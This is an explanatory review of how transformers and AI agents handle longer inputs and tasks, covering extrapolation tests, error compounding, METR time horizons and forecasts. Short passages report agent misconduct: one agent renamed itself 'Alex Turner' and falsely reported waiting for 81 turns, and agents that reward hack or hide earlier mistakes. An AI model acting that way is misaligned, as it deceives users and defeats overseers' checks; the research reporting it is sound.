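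They compared the test with tiny trained transformers, whose token vectors had 64 entries. The models were trained on lengths up to 20 and evaluated on lengths up to 80, with five seeds for each of 35 combinations of task and positional encoding. In one-layer, one-head models, six combinations extrapolated with an accuracy of at least 50%. The test's value was 1.00 for all six and at most 0.36 for the other 29.

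The table compares $\alpha_L$ with accuracy for some of the combinations at length 60:

| Encoding | Token to attend to | $\alpha_L$ | Accuracy, one layer | Accuracy, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | Previous | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| RoPE | Half the input back (copying) | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Sinusoidal | Three back | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Learned absolute | First | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
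| Learned absolute | Previous | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| ALiBi | Previous | 0.00 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| NoPE | First | 0.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

The last two rows show that a low value does not reliably predict failure in deeper models, which can use the content of tokens or combine several heads. A high value still predicted success correctly in 94% of cases with two layers and 97% with four. High values were sometimes wrong even with one layer. For example, RoPE models that had to attend to the first token had an $\alpha_L$ of 0.80 at length 30 but an accuracy of only 0.13.

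Values of $\alpha_L$ between 0 and 1 did not indicate how well a model would do, so Han and colleagues don't offer it as a graded predictor. It also predicted no better than the rule of thumb that relative encodings handle fixed distances and absolute encodings handle fixed positions. They looked for a case where the test would beat this rule, using a version of RoPE with slow rotations, but instead found one where the test wrongly predicted failure. The test is mainly useful for explaining why the rule of thumb works.

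The comparison was also not entirely blind. Han and colleagues adopted their way of choosing the initial attention scores, one of several possible, because it agreed better with the trained models than an alternative did (a rank correlation of 0.91 versus 0.56).

The theory doesn't cover tasks whose answers depend on the content of tokens, such as addition and sorting. $\alpha_L$ also depends only on the encoding and the task, so it is the same for every seed and can't distinguish two runs of the same set-up. Predictions from the task alone, such as those based on C-RASP, have the same limit. Both can still be used to identify set-ups that have no hope of extrapolating.

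### Attention patterns and circuits

If runs with the same training accuracy have learned different rules, the difference should be visible inside the network. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* tested this with 270 of its parenthesis models, which had 53,000 to 153,000 parameters and could learn either the counting rule or the nesting rule. The researchers looked for attention heads that distinguish positions where more parentheses have closed than opened, and predicted that a model with at least one such head would follow the nesting rule.

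They needed only in-distribution strings to find these heads. They also trained a second predictor on general attention statistics, such as the largest weight, and compared both with a predictor that knew only the number of layers, the number of heads and the amount of weight decay. The scores below give the probability that a predictor ranks a random nesting model above a random model of another kind, so 0.5 is guessing:

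| Predictor | New models, familiar settings | New models, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of the attention head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For familiar settings, the internal measurements were less accurate predictors than knowing how the model had been trained. They were more useful for combinations of depth and weight decay that the predictors had not been trained on. In another test, on 79 language models with 19 million parameters and identical settings, a similar attention pattern predicted which grammar rule a model had learned with a score of 0.76. This is close to what a forecaster needs because it distinguishes between seeds. However, the new sentences and strings differed from the training data in structure rather than length.

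The attention patterns predicted the rule without necessarily causing it. Forcing every head to attend equally to all tokens made models with one type of these heads follow the nesting rule more often, so that pattern had made models less likely to follow the rule it predicted. Such a pattern can still be a useful predictor, but there is less reason to expect it to keep working if the training method changes.

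Studies that do concern length have mostly identified circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation, after training. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* found that models learn one of two methods for tracking shuffles. Some combine neighbouring shuffles step by step, while others first work out whether the overall result takes an even or odd number of swaps. Models that used the step-by-step method generally extrapolated further.

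*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) examined three-layer looped transformers trained on chains of up to 12 hops. The models kept the current entity at a fixed position and reused the same computation to select each new relation. At 15 hops, the researchers could still recover the correct entity every time. This mechanism explains how the models succeeded, but the researchers didn't use it to predict which new runs would succeed. Cai and colleagues found that a six-layer model extrapolated better at checkpoints where two tasks shared attention heads, but they didn't use this finding to predict the success of new runs either.

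A score developed for image classifiers suggests a way to predict extrapolation from a model's circuits. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri et al., 2026) compares the circuits that a classifier uses for each category across different styles of image, such as photographs and sketches. The score is high if the circuit for "dog" stays the same across styles and differs from the circuit for "horse". Across 48 classifiers, including standard networks with tens of millions of parameters, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on a style left out of training. The best of three older similarity measures reached 0.58. A similar score for length might compare a model's circuits on short and medium inputs, but Banerjee and colleagues tested only images.

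### Warnings during training

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, ran the most careful test of a forecast made during training, but the forecast was of induction rather than extrapolation. It predicts when a two-layer transformer will learn induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. A head that attends to the previous token usually forms first. In 30 runs that differed only in seed, when this head formed had a rank correlation of 0.977 with when induction appeared, about 975 steps later. Training loss ranked the runs equally well, but only about 50 steps before induction appeared.

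Howe then applied the rule, without changing it further, to new runs. The rule predicted a 300-step window, which contained the right time in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs on a new artificial language. It gave no false alarms in runs that Howe had designed to prevent induction from developing.

Howe found two weaknesses in the rule by trying to break it. First, in a language where attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, the head formed in all ten runs that couldn't learn induction, so the rule gave a false alarm in each. Also requiring early signs of the behaviour removed the false alarms. Second, halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay between the head forming and the skill appearing. Howe replaced the fixed delay with a proportional one, in which the warning comes about 84% of the way to the skill's appearance. This version was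 right in all five runs of another blind test.

These forecasts predict when a skill will appear, but not whether it will. All 30 ordinary runs learned induction, while the runs that failed were trained on data without repetition or had only one layer. Zhao and colleagues' runs are harder to predict because some succeed and others fail under identical conditions. A forecaster would also need to know which part of the network to monitor, which is unknown for most tasks.

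Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, avoids that requirement by using general measurements such as loss, confidence and the size of weight changes. The models were tiny image classifiers trained to sort handwritten digits into two groups, with a coloured pixel that indicated the correct group. In many runs, accuracy on images without the pixel kept pace at first and then fell behind.

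Monin trained a simple predictor to say whether a lasting gap would open within the next 200 steps, using only measurements on images with the pixel. It was right 74% of the time on held-out runs, compared with 50% for guessing, and 72% and 71% of the time on two fresh batches of runs. The predictor needed recent history as well as the latest measurements. On runs where no gap ever appeared, it gave a false alarm 3% of the time, while a version that used only the latest measurements did so at least 75% of the time.

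The full predictor's accuracy fell to 58% on a different kind of network. A similar predictor might detect when a transformer is about to lose its ability to extrapolate. To train it, developers would need records of many earlier runs, including accuracy on long inputs at each stage. Those runs might have to use nearly the same architecture as the new model.

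## Why do AI agents fail more often on longer tasks?

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running a command. A program carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input before the next choice. The surrounding software, called the harness, supplies the tools and controls what stays in the input. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, but a task can be long in several ways, and not all of them involve extrapolation.

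### Four kinds of length

- **Tokens in context:** how much text the model reads when it chooses an action.
- **Actions taken:** how many times the agent goes round the loop.
- **Dependent decisions:** how many decisions in a row rely on the one before.
- **Human working time:** how long a skilled person needs for the same task.

Renaming 500 files one by one takes 500 actions but almost no decisions that depend on earlier ones, whereas a hard proof may take many such decisions and only one action.

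Failure can also increase the number of actions an agent takes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into eighty operations. They also describe a run that was long because the agent had failed. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

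*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) points out that an agent can do a long task in a short context if the harness summarises its progress. If each action adds 1,000 tokens, the full history reaches 500,000 tokens after 500 actions. If the agent instead writes a 2,000-token summary after every 20 actions and continues from that alone, its input never exceeds about 22,000 tokens. The task still has as many dependent decisions, and the agent loses any fact that the summary leaves out.

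Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, built a harness of this kind. A manager keeps a record of the task and sets the next subtask, an executor does it in a fresh context, and an auditor inspects the result before the manager updates the record. With this harness, Qwen 3.7-Plus rose from 69.7% to 77.2% on a benchmark of command-line tasks. The model's weights hadn't changed, so some of its earlier failures came from how the task was run. Some of the gain may have come from the auditor rather than from shorter contexts.

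### If every step has to succeed

If all $n$ steps of a task have to succeed, and each does so independently with probability $p$, the chance of success is $p^n$, as with the moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Setting this to one half and taking logarithms gives the length at which the agent has an even chance:

$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p}$$

If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it succeeds half the time on tasks of about 69 steps for $p = 0.99$ and 693 for $p = 0.999$. In this model the agent is as accurate on the last step as on the first, so it can fail most long tasks without any failure of extrapolation. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) stresses that small gains in step accuracy can greatly increase the length of task an agent can complete. Raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 looks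 negligible on a one-step test, but here it makes the achievable task ten times longer.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to human working time, using results from the research organisation METR. If the agent is equally likely to fail in each minute's worth of human work, its success rate on a task that takes a person $t$ minutes is

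$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

An agent's half-life, $T_{50}$, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes 50% of one-day tasks completes 25% of two-day ones. It should succeed 80% of the time on tasks 0.32 half-lives long, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth of a half-life long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% and 80% lengths were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise.

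People's success rates fell more slowly. They were about 50% on 1.5-hour tasks and still above 20% on 12-hour tasks, where the formula predicts 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives.) Ord suggests that people may be better at fixing earlier mistakes, though combining results from people of different abilities would produce a similar curve.

### Objections to a constant failure rate

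Agents can correct errors. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps but repairs 90% of them, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error. The task length at which it succeeds half the time then rises from 69 steps to 693.

Steps also differ in difficulty. If an agent fails one step of a task half the time and never fails the other 68, it completes the task 50% of the time, and adding more steps that it never fails won't lower that rate.

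In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis of the METR data that used a more flexible curve:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the time scale. With $k = 1$ the failure rate is constant, and with $k < 1$ it falls as the task goes on. The estimates of $k$ were around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. If $k$ is below 1 for agents, they do better on very long tasks, and worse on very short ones, than they would with a constant failure rate and the same half-life.

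However, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose the agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half the tasks and 1,000 minutes on the rest. It then completes 47% of 100-minute tasks and 44% of 200-minute tasks, whereas a single constant failure rate that gave 47% at 100 minutes would give 22% at 200. The failure rate is constant within every task, but it seems to fall over time because almost all the long tasks that the agent completes are of the easier kind.

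*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that such a success curve can never rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Comparing repeated short runs with one long run provides more information. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to complete a 30-minute task twice in a row as an equally demanding 60-minute task once. If the rate rises within each task, the agent is more likely to complete both short runs.

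Zhao applied this test to METR's repeated runs and found no evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in the older data release, the runs suggested a rising rate. In the newer release, the result depended on how researchers obtained the human times. The method assumes that runs are independent and that difficulty per minute doesn't change with task length, so a rising rate could also mean that long tasks are harder for agents than their human times suggest.

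### Execution without planning

The $p^n$ formula also assumes that one error doesn't make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The input includes a dictionary that assigns common words numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "grape" is −5, receiving "apple" and then "grape" gives totals of 12 and then 7.

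Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, even when both could do a single step almost perfectly. Majority voting over many answers from one model brought little of this benefit.

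Accuracy per turn also fell as a run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a set containing a chosen share of errors. They then checked whether, at turn 100, the model added the right number to the previous total, so that inherited mistakes didn't count as new ones.

Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Models with over 200 billion parameters largely avoided this drop. Wrong answers in the history lowered accuracy further, and increasing model size didn't help. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a history of errors with more errors.

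Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct answer rather than a likely continuation. The set-up also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so they worked on each turn more independently. Hiding older turns also helped models that did not reason, but this works only when the model needs just the latest total. Asking models to recheck their totals had mixed results.

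Reasoning also allowed models to add far more numbers in one turn. Without it, even the largest models tested couldn't reliably add more than about six. At 80% accuracy, reasoning let GPT-5 add 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the $p^n$ formula, GPT-5 made about one error per 10,000 steps. However, a model can add a list in any order, so the steps don't have to depend on each other. The researchers therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, and reasoning again helped substantially.

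Self-conditioning may also occur in practical tasks. Sinha and colleagues judged that 20 to 48% of annotated failures on three agent benchmarks looked like self-conditioning. The estimate is rough, because an agent that repeats a mistake may just have a bad plan.

### Follow-ups from 2026

The two closest follow-ups used open models. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave 400 records, one at a time, to Qwen3-8B without reasoning. The model had to count the records, add two numbers in each and flag any code it had seen before. In 20 runs it never miscounted. Its error rate at flagging repeats rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after. But it missed codes from 5 or 40 records back no more often late in the run than early. The extra errors came from repeats at least 150 records back and from false alarms on new codes. Later steps were partly harder,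 so a rising error rate doesn't necessarily mean a model is getting worse at steps of the same difficulty.

The counter was easy to disrupt. When Serval put irrelevant text before each record, the model miscounted in all 20 runs. In another experiment, Serval added 10 to one of the model's counts, and the model carried on from the wrong number every time. With a reminder of the true count before each record, the model returned to the correct count within two steps.

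Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a fixed-length code, through 196 dependent tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to carry four large numbers from call to call. It got 21 of the 34 finished runs (62%) exactly right, whereas 99% accuracy per step would give 14%. But another 71 runs, including some that the researchers aborted during development, never produced an answer.

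The model Pai and Xian tested failed early when they removed its previous reasoning from the input, and moving that reasoning into the visible part of the conversation didn't help. The format of a model's earlier work therefore seems to matter as well as the content. However, Sinha and colleagues' reasoning models still worked without their previous reasoning.

Stronger models still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D scenes in which one event sets off the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 (running in Claude Code) scored about a fifth as high on 13-stage chains as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra declined least when it ran in the Codex harness, which again suggests that the weights alone don't determine the result.

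### Lost state, bad plans and ignored evidence

Only some of these look like failures of length extrapolation. The closest match is the drop in accuracy at turn 100 with a correct history. The missed codes in Serval's experiment are similar, because the model had to find a match in a growing text. But Serval's longest input had 24,401 tokens, well within the 40,960-token window, and attention dilution could explain such errors even at lengths seen in training. It is harder to tell whether agents also fail at depth extrapolation, since the depth of their training tasks is unknown.

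Many other failures involve wrong state, a mistaken record of what the agent has done or found. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests data analysis over many turns, the largest group of long-task errors came from steps that were correct in themselves but used wrong earlier results, while failure to recall information was less common. In one 64-step run analyzed in *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026), the model lacked a value it needed in 19 steps and inherited an error from an earlier step in 26, but made no independent calculation errors.

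Poor planning and poor recovery are also common. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 56 of them, the fault was in a plan or policy, so returning the agent to an earlier state would only have repeated it. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run ended, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

The first fault typically came 18% of the way through the run. This suggests that agents often go wrong early rather than getting worse as the run goes on, although the annotation rules favoured early faults because annotators had to mark the first one that led to the failure. The study included only failed runs, so it can't show how often successful agents make similar mistakes and recover.

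Mistakes can also stay hidden for many steps. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of agents that operate computer applications, the median delay between an error and the first clear sign of it was 17 steps. In 60% of cases, that sign appeared only at the final step.

### Does practice on shorter tasks carry over?

Training on long tasks is expensive. Reproducing a research paper can take an agent over 12 hours, and the record of its work doesn't fit in the context window. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *KLong*, trained a 106-billion-parameter agent for this by collecting thousands of long runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and cutting them into overlapping pieces. Each piece began with the task and the paper. They then used reinforcement learning on runs that they stopped after 2 hours, then 4, then 6. The scores on PaperBench, a test of reproducing papers, were:

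| Training so far | Score |
|---|---|
| General training, including coding, maths and search | 38.6 |
| Plus pieces of long runs | 55.9 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | 57.3 |
| Plus 4-hour limit | 58.7 |
| Plus 6-hour limit | 62.6 |

The agent worked for an average of 1.5 hours after general training alone, but 8.9 hours after training on pieces of long runs. General training had therefore not taught it to keep working, though some of the gain may come from copying a stronger model rather than from the length of the examples.

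The reinforcement learning comes closer to testing whether training on shorter runs helps with longer tasks. Even training on runs cut off after two hours slightly improved scores on tasks that can take much longer, though the agent had already learned from long runs by then. The largest gain came with the 6-hour limit, but that version had also had the most training. Reinforcement learning improved results on shorter tasks only a little, from 304 to 314 of 500 bug fixes and from 7 to 8 of 48 command-line tasks.

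A direct test would be to train an agent on tasks up to a certain length, then evaluate it on longer tasks of the same kind with the same harness, as researchers have done with addition. By the $p^n$ formula, training on short tasks should help with long ones if it makes each step more reliable. It is less likely to teach an agent to recover from mistakes that take longer to show up than the training tasks last.

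## Can results on short tasks forecast behaviour on long ones?

Testing an agent on a month of work is slow and expensive, so people forecast its performance from shorter tasks. Most of these forecasts use the time horizon, the task length at which METR predicts an agent will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. Task length here means the time a human expert needs to complete the task.

Researchers can use the time horizon to predict a single model's success on tasks longer than those in the test, or they can extend the trend across successive models to predict the time horizons of future ones. The trend provides little evidence about extrapolation, because each new model also has new training, which may include longer tasks.

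### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time-horizon measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

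An agent then attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which METR (2026) sets out in a note on its modelling assumptions. For a task of length $t$, the predicted chance of success is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, $h$ was about 12 hours and $\beta$ about 0.6. The curve gives an 80% success rate for tasks of about 1.2 hours.

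A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR requires a task to be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### Predicting one model's success on longer tasks

The forecast for longer tasks depends heavily on the choice of curve. The table compares METR's curve for Opus 4.6 with a constant failure rate, the model that Ord first proposed, using the same 12-hour horizon:

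| Task length | Logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 82% | 94% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 25% |
| 120 hours | 20% | 0.1% |

At 120 hours the two predictions differ by a factor of about 200. None of the roughly 230 tasks in METR's suite took longer than 30 hours, so the data could not show which prediction was more accurate.

Mistakes on very short tasks also affect the estimate for long ones. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the fitted curve became steeper, which lowered the estimated 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 even though the model's record had improved. A handful of tasks can matter just as much. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the horizon fell to about 7 hours, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a few public machine-learning research tasks.

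The human times add further uncertainty. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that correcting for this noise might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%. But METR ignores failed human attempts, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting them raises the horizons by 28 to 47%.

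### Does every task of the same length have the same chance?

METR's results for GPT-5 show that task length is only part of what determines success. METR looked at tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A constant failure rate that is the same for all tasks can't produce this pattern. With such a rate, every task in the range would have a success rate between 40% and 63%. GPT-5 would then get the same result on all six runs for only about 3 to 7% of the tasks, but METR found this for two-thirds of them. METR later revised GPT-5's horizon to 214 minutes, but that raises the expected share to 17% at most.

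The failure rate could still be constant within each task if it differed enough between tasks. A two-hour task has an even chance of six successes in a row if its half-life is 12 hours, and of six failures in a row if its half-life is about 38 minutes. The failure rates per minute would therefore have to differ by a factor of about 19 between tasks of the same length.

This limits what a horizon can predict about a particular task. A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks mostly means that the agent can do some kinds and not others. Someone with one task to delegate may learn more from a few trial runs on shorter tasks of the same kind than from the horizon.

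### The trend across models

METR's dataset from March 2025 showed the best models' horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number of tasks of at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, and the other lengths were estimates. METR compared the doubling times:

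| Models released | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures for 2019 match partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. The new tasks changed the trend for later models. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214.

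The choice of starting year matters even more. In the right-hand column, horizons grow 3.6-fold in a year if the trend starts in 2019, 6.9-fold if it starts in 2023 and 17-fold if it starts in 2024. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in late 2025, so the three trends imply horizons of about 19, 37 and 92 hours a year later.

By spring 2026 the best models were close to the limit of what the suite could measure. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

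METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks than before. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the task length that models can handle doubles about every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, a week-long task is close to the 37 hours that the trend since 2023 predicted, though the tasks have changed.

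### How far to trust the trend

The doubling time is more reliable than the individual horizons. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the ratio between two horizons would stay the same. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But an error that grows with task length would change the ratio. Such an error could arise if METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data.

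Equal multiples of human time also don't always represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the easy range after 2023, which may explain part of the faster growth in time horizons in those years.

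A trend can also change when its causes change. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January data, had already estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, or tenfold growth per year. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending and could no longer grow as fast. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

We can't tell from prediction loss where the trend is going. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Two indexes that combine many capability tests show no such acceleration. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, which would affect test scores but not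 the base model's loss. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly improved capabilities while hardly changing the loss.

### How the forecasts have done

In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast what the longest 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The longest measured horizon at the time was about five hours, and extrapolating the long-run trend gave slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year.

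Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6's time horizon had been estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. That was still below her median forecast for the end of the year, but ten months remained. Opus 4.6 had also solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

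If the working week reported in November is a 50% horizon, it is well above Cotra's first median and about equal to the top of her range, but less than half her revised guess. The comparison is rough because the suite had changed and models newer than GPT-6 Astra were already available. Still, one strong result in February seems to have shifted her forecast from too low to too high.

Other earlier expectations were too high. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) describes having seen fairly strong arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, measured that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours.

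Cotra also questions whether horizons will remain meaningful for very long tasks. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people because each action depends on everything before it, but a month-long software project divides fairly easily into parts. If all long projects could be divided this way, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could manage projects of any size by handing out the parts. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing up a six-month project precisely enough might take two months.

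### Work that is hard to score

METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check. Much real work has neither property, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

The November update included tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

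Tests on everyday work had similar results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores, measured as the task length at 80% success, were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data for the same models, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Part of this gap may come from the 80% threshold, because even a perfect agent can't reach it if more than a fifth of the tasks that employees assign are impossible as stated. But the gap is large enough that a horizon from METR's suite shouldn't be used as an estimate of the horizon on office work.

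### Does conduct carry over?

Forecasting whether an agent will complete a long task is a separate problem from forecasting how it will behave along the way, because an agent can complete the task and still mislead its user or ignore an instruction.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied one aspect of conduct, whether a model makes the same mistake each time. They ran each question at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

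$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the runs are from correct on average, and variance is how much they differ from each other. Suppose an agent's code passes a check in a fraction $p$ of runs. The error is $1-p$, of which $(1-p)^2$ is bias and $p(1-p)$ is variance. All the error is bias if the code never passes, and half of it is variance if the code passes half the time. Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" to mean variance's share of the error.

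Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on exam questions, software bugs and questions about AI safety. In every setting, errors were less consistent on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers then compared runs of the same question. Errors were clearly less consistent in the longer half of the runs than in the shorter half, though accuracy was similar. This rules out differences between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't show that length causes the inconsistency, because a model may reason longer when it is unsure.

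In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced the inconsistency.

Hägele and colleagues expect failures on long tasks to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This prediction goes well beyond their data, which come from models released in 2025 and tasks much shorter than a working week. An agent could also have a consistent wrong goal that affects its behaviour only in rare situations, even if variance accounts for a high share of its error. Still, the result suggests that a single run is a poor guide to how an agent will behave on long tasks.

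There is less evidence about honesty and instruction-following. This study asked its safety questions separately rather than within long tasks, so the results don't show whether an agent still follows a rule hundreds of actions after receiving it. The agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner" shows that behaviour can go wrong in a long run, but one case is too few to estimate how often this happens.

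Longer tasks give an agent more chances to break a rule, even if its behaviour doesn't get worse. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule at each action, it breaks it in 2% of 20-action tasks and 86% of 2,000-action tasks. Many short tests could measure this rate, but they could not reveal misconduct that depends on a long history, such as hiding a mistake made 500 actions earlier.

Some agents reward hack, meaning they get a passing score without doing the task properly, and this can also distort measurements of success. METR searches for such runs with language models, with keywords and by hand, and several people then review the flagged runs. If longer runs are harder to check, more of these false successes may go undetected.

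### Do results from small models apply to agents?

In experiments with small transformers, unlike tests of commercial agents, researchers know exactly what the models trained on. They can therefore show that a model can be perfectly accurate within the training range and fail completely beyond it, and that the random seed alone can determine whether it fails.

Some causes of failure on long inputs also apply to models of any size. The proof that attention must eventually dilute as inputs grow holds for large models, and commercial models misalign digits and miss carries in long sums much as small models do.

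However, the numbers from small models don't transfer to commercial models. Nobody outside the companies knows the longest or deepest task a commercial model was trained on, and pretraining on varied text may help the model handle longer or deeper tasks. Agents can also write down intermediate results, run programs, correct mistakes and work from summaries that keep their inputs short.

Small models often fail abruptly just past their training length, whereas METR's success curves fall gradually. This difference may be partly due to averaging, since each curve covers many kinds of task. On tasks near its time horizon, GPT-5 mostly either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt, so an agent could have a sharp limit on each kind of task and still produce a smooth curve. To find such limits, developers would have to lengthen one kind of task at a time, as researchers do with addition.
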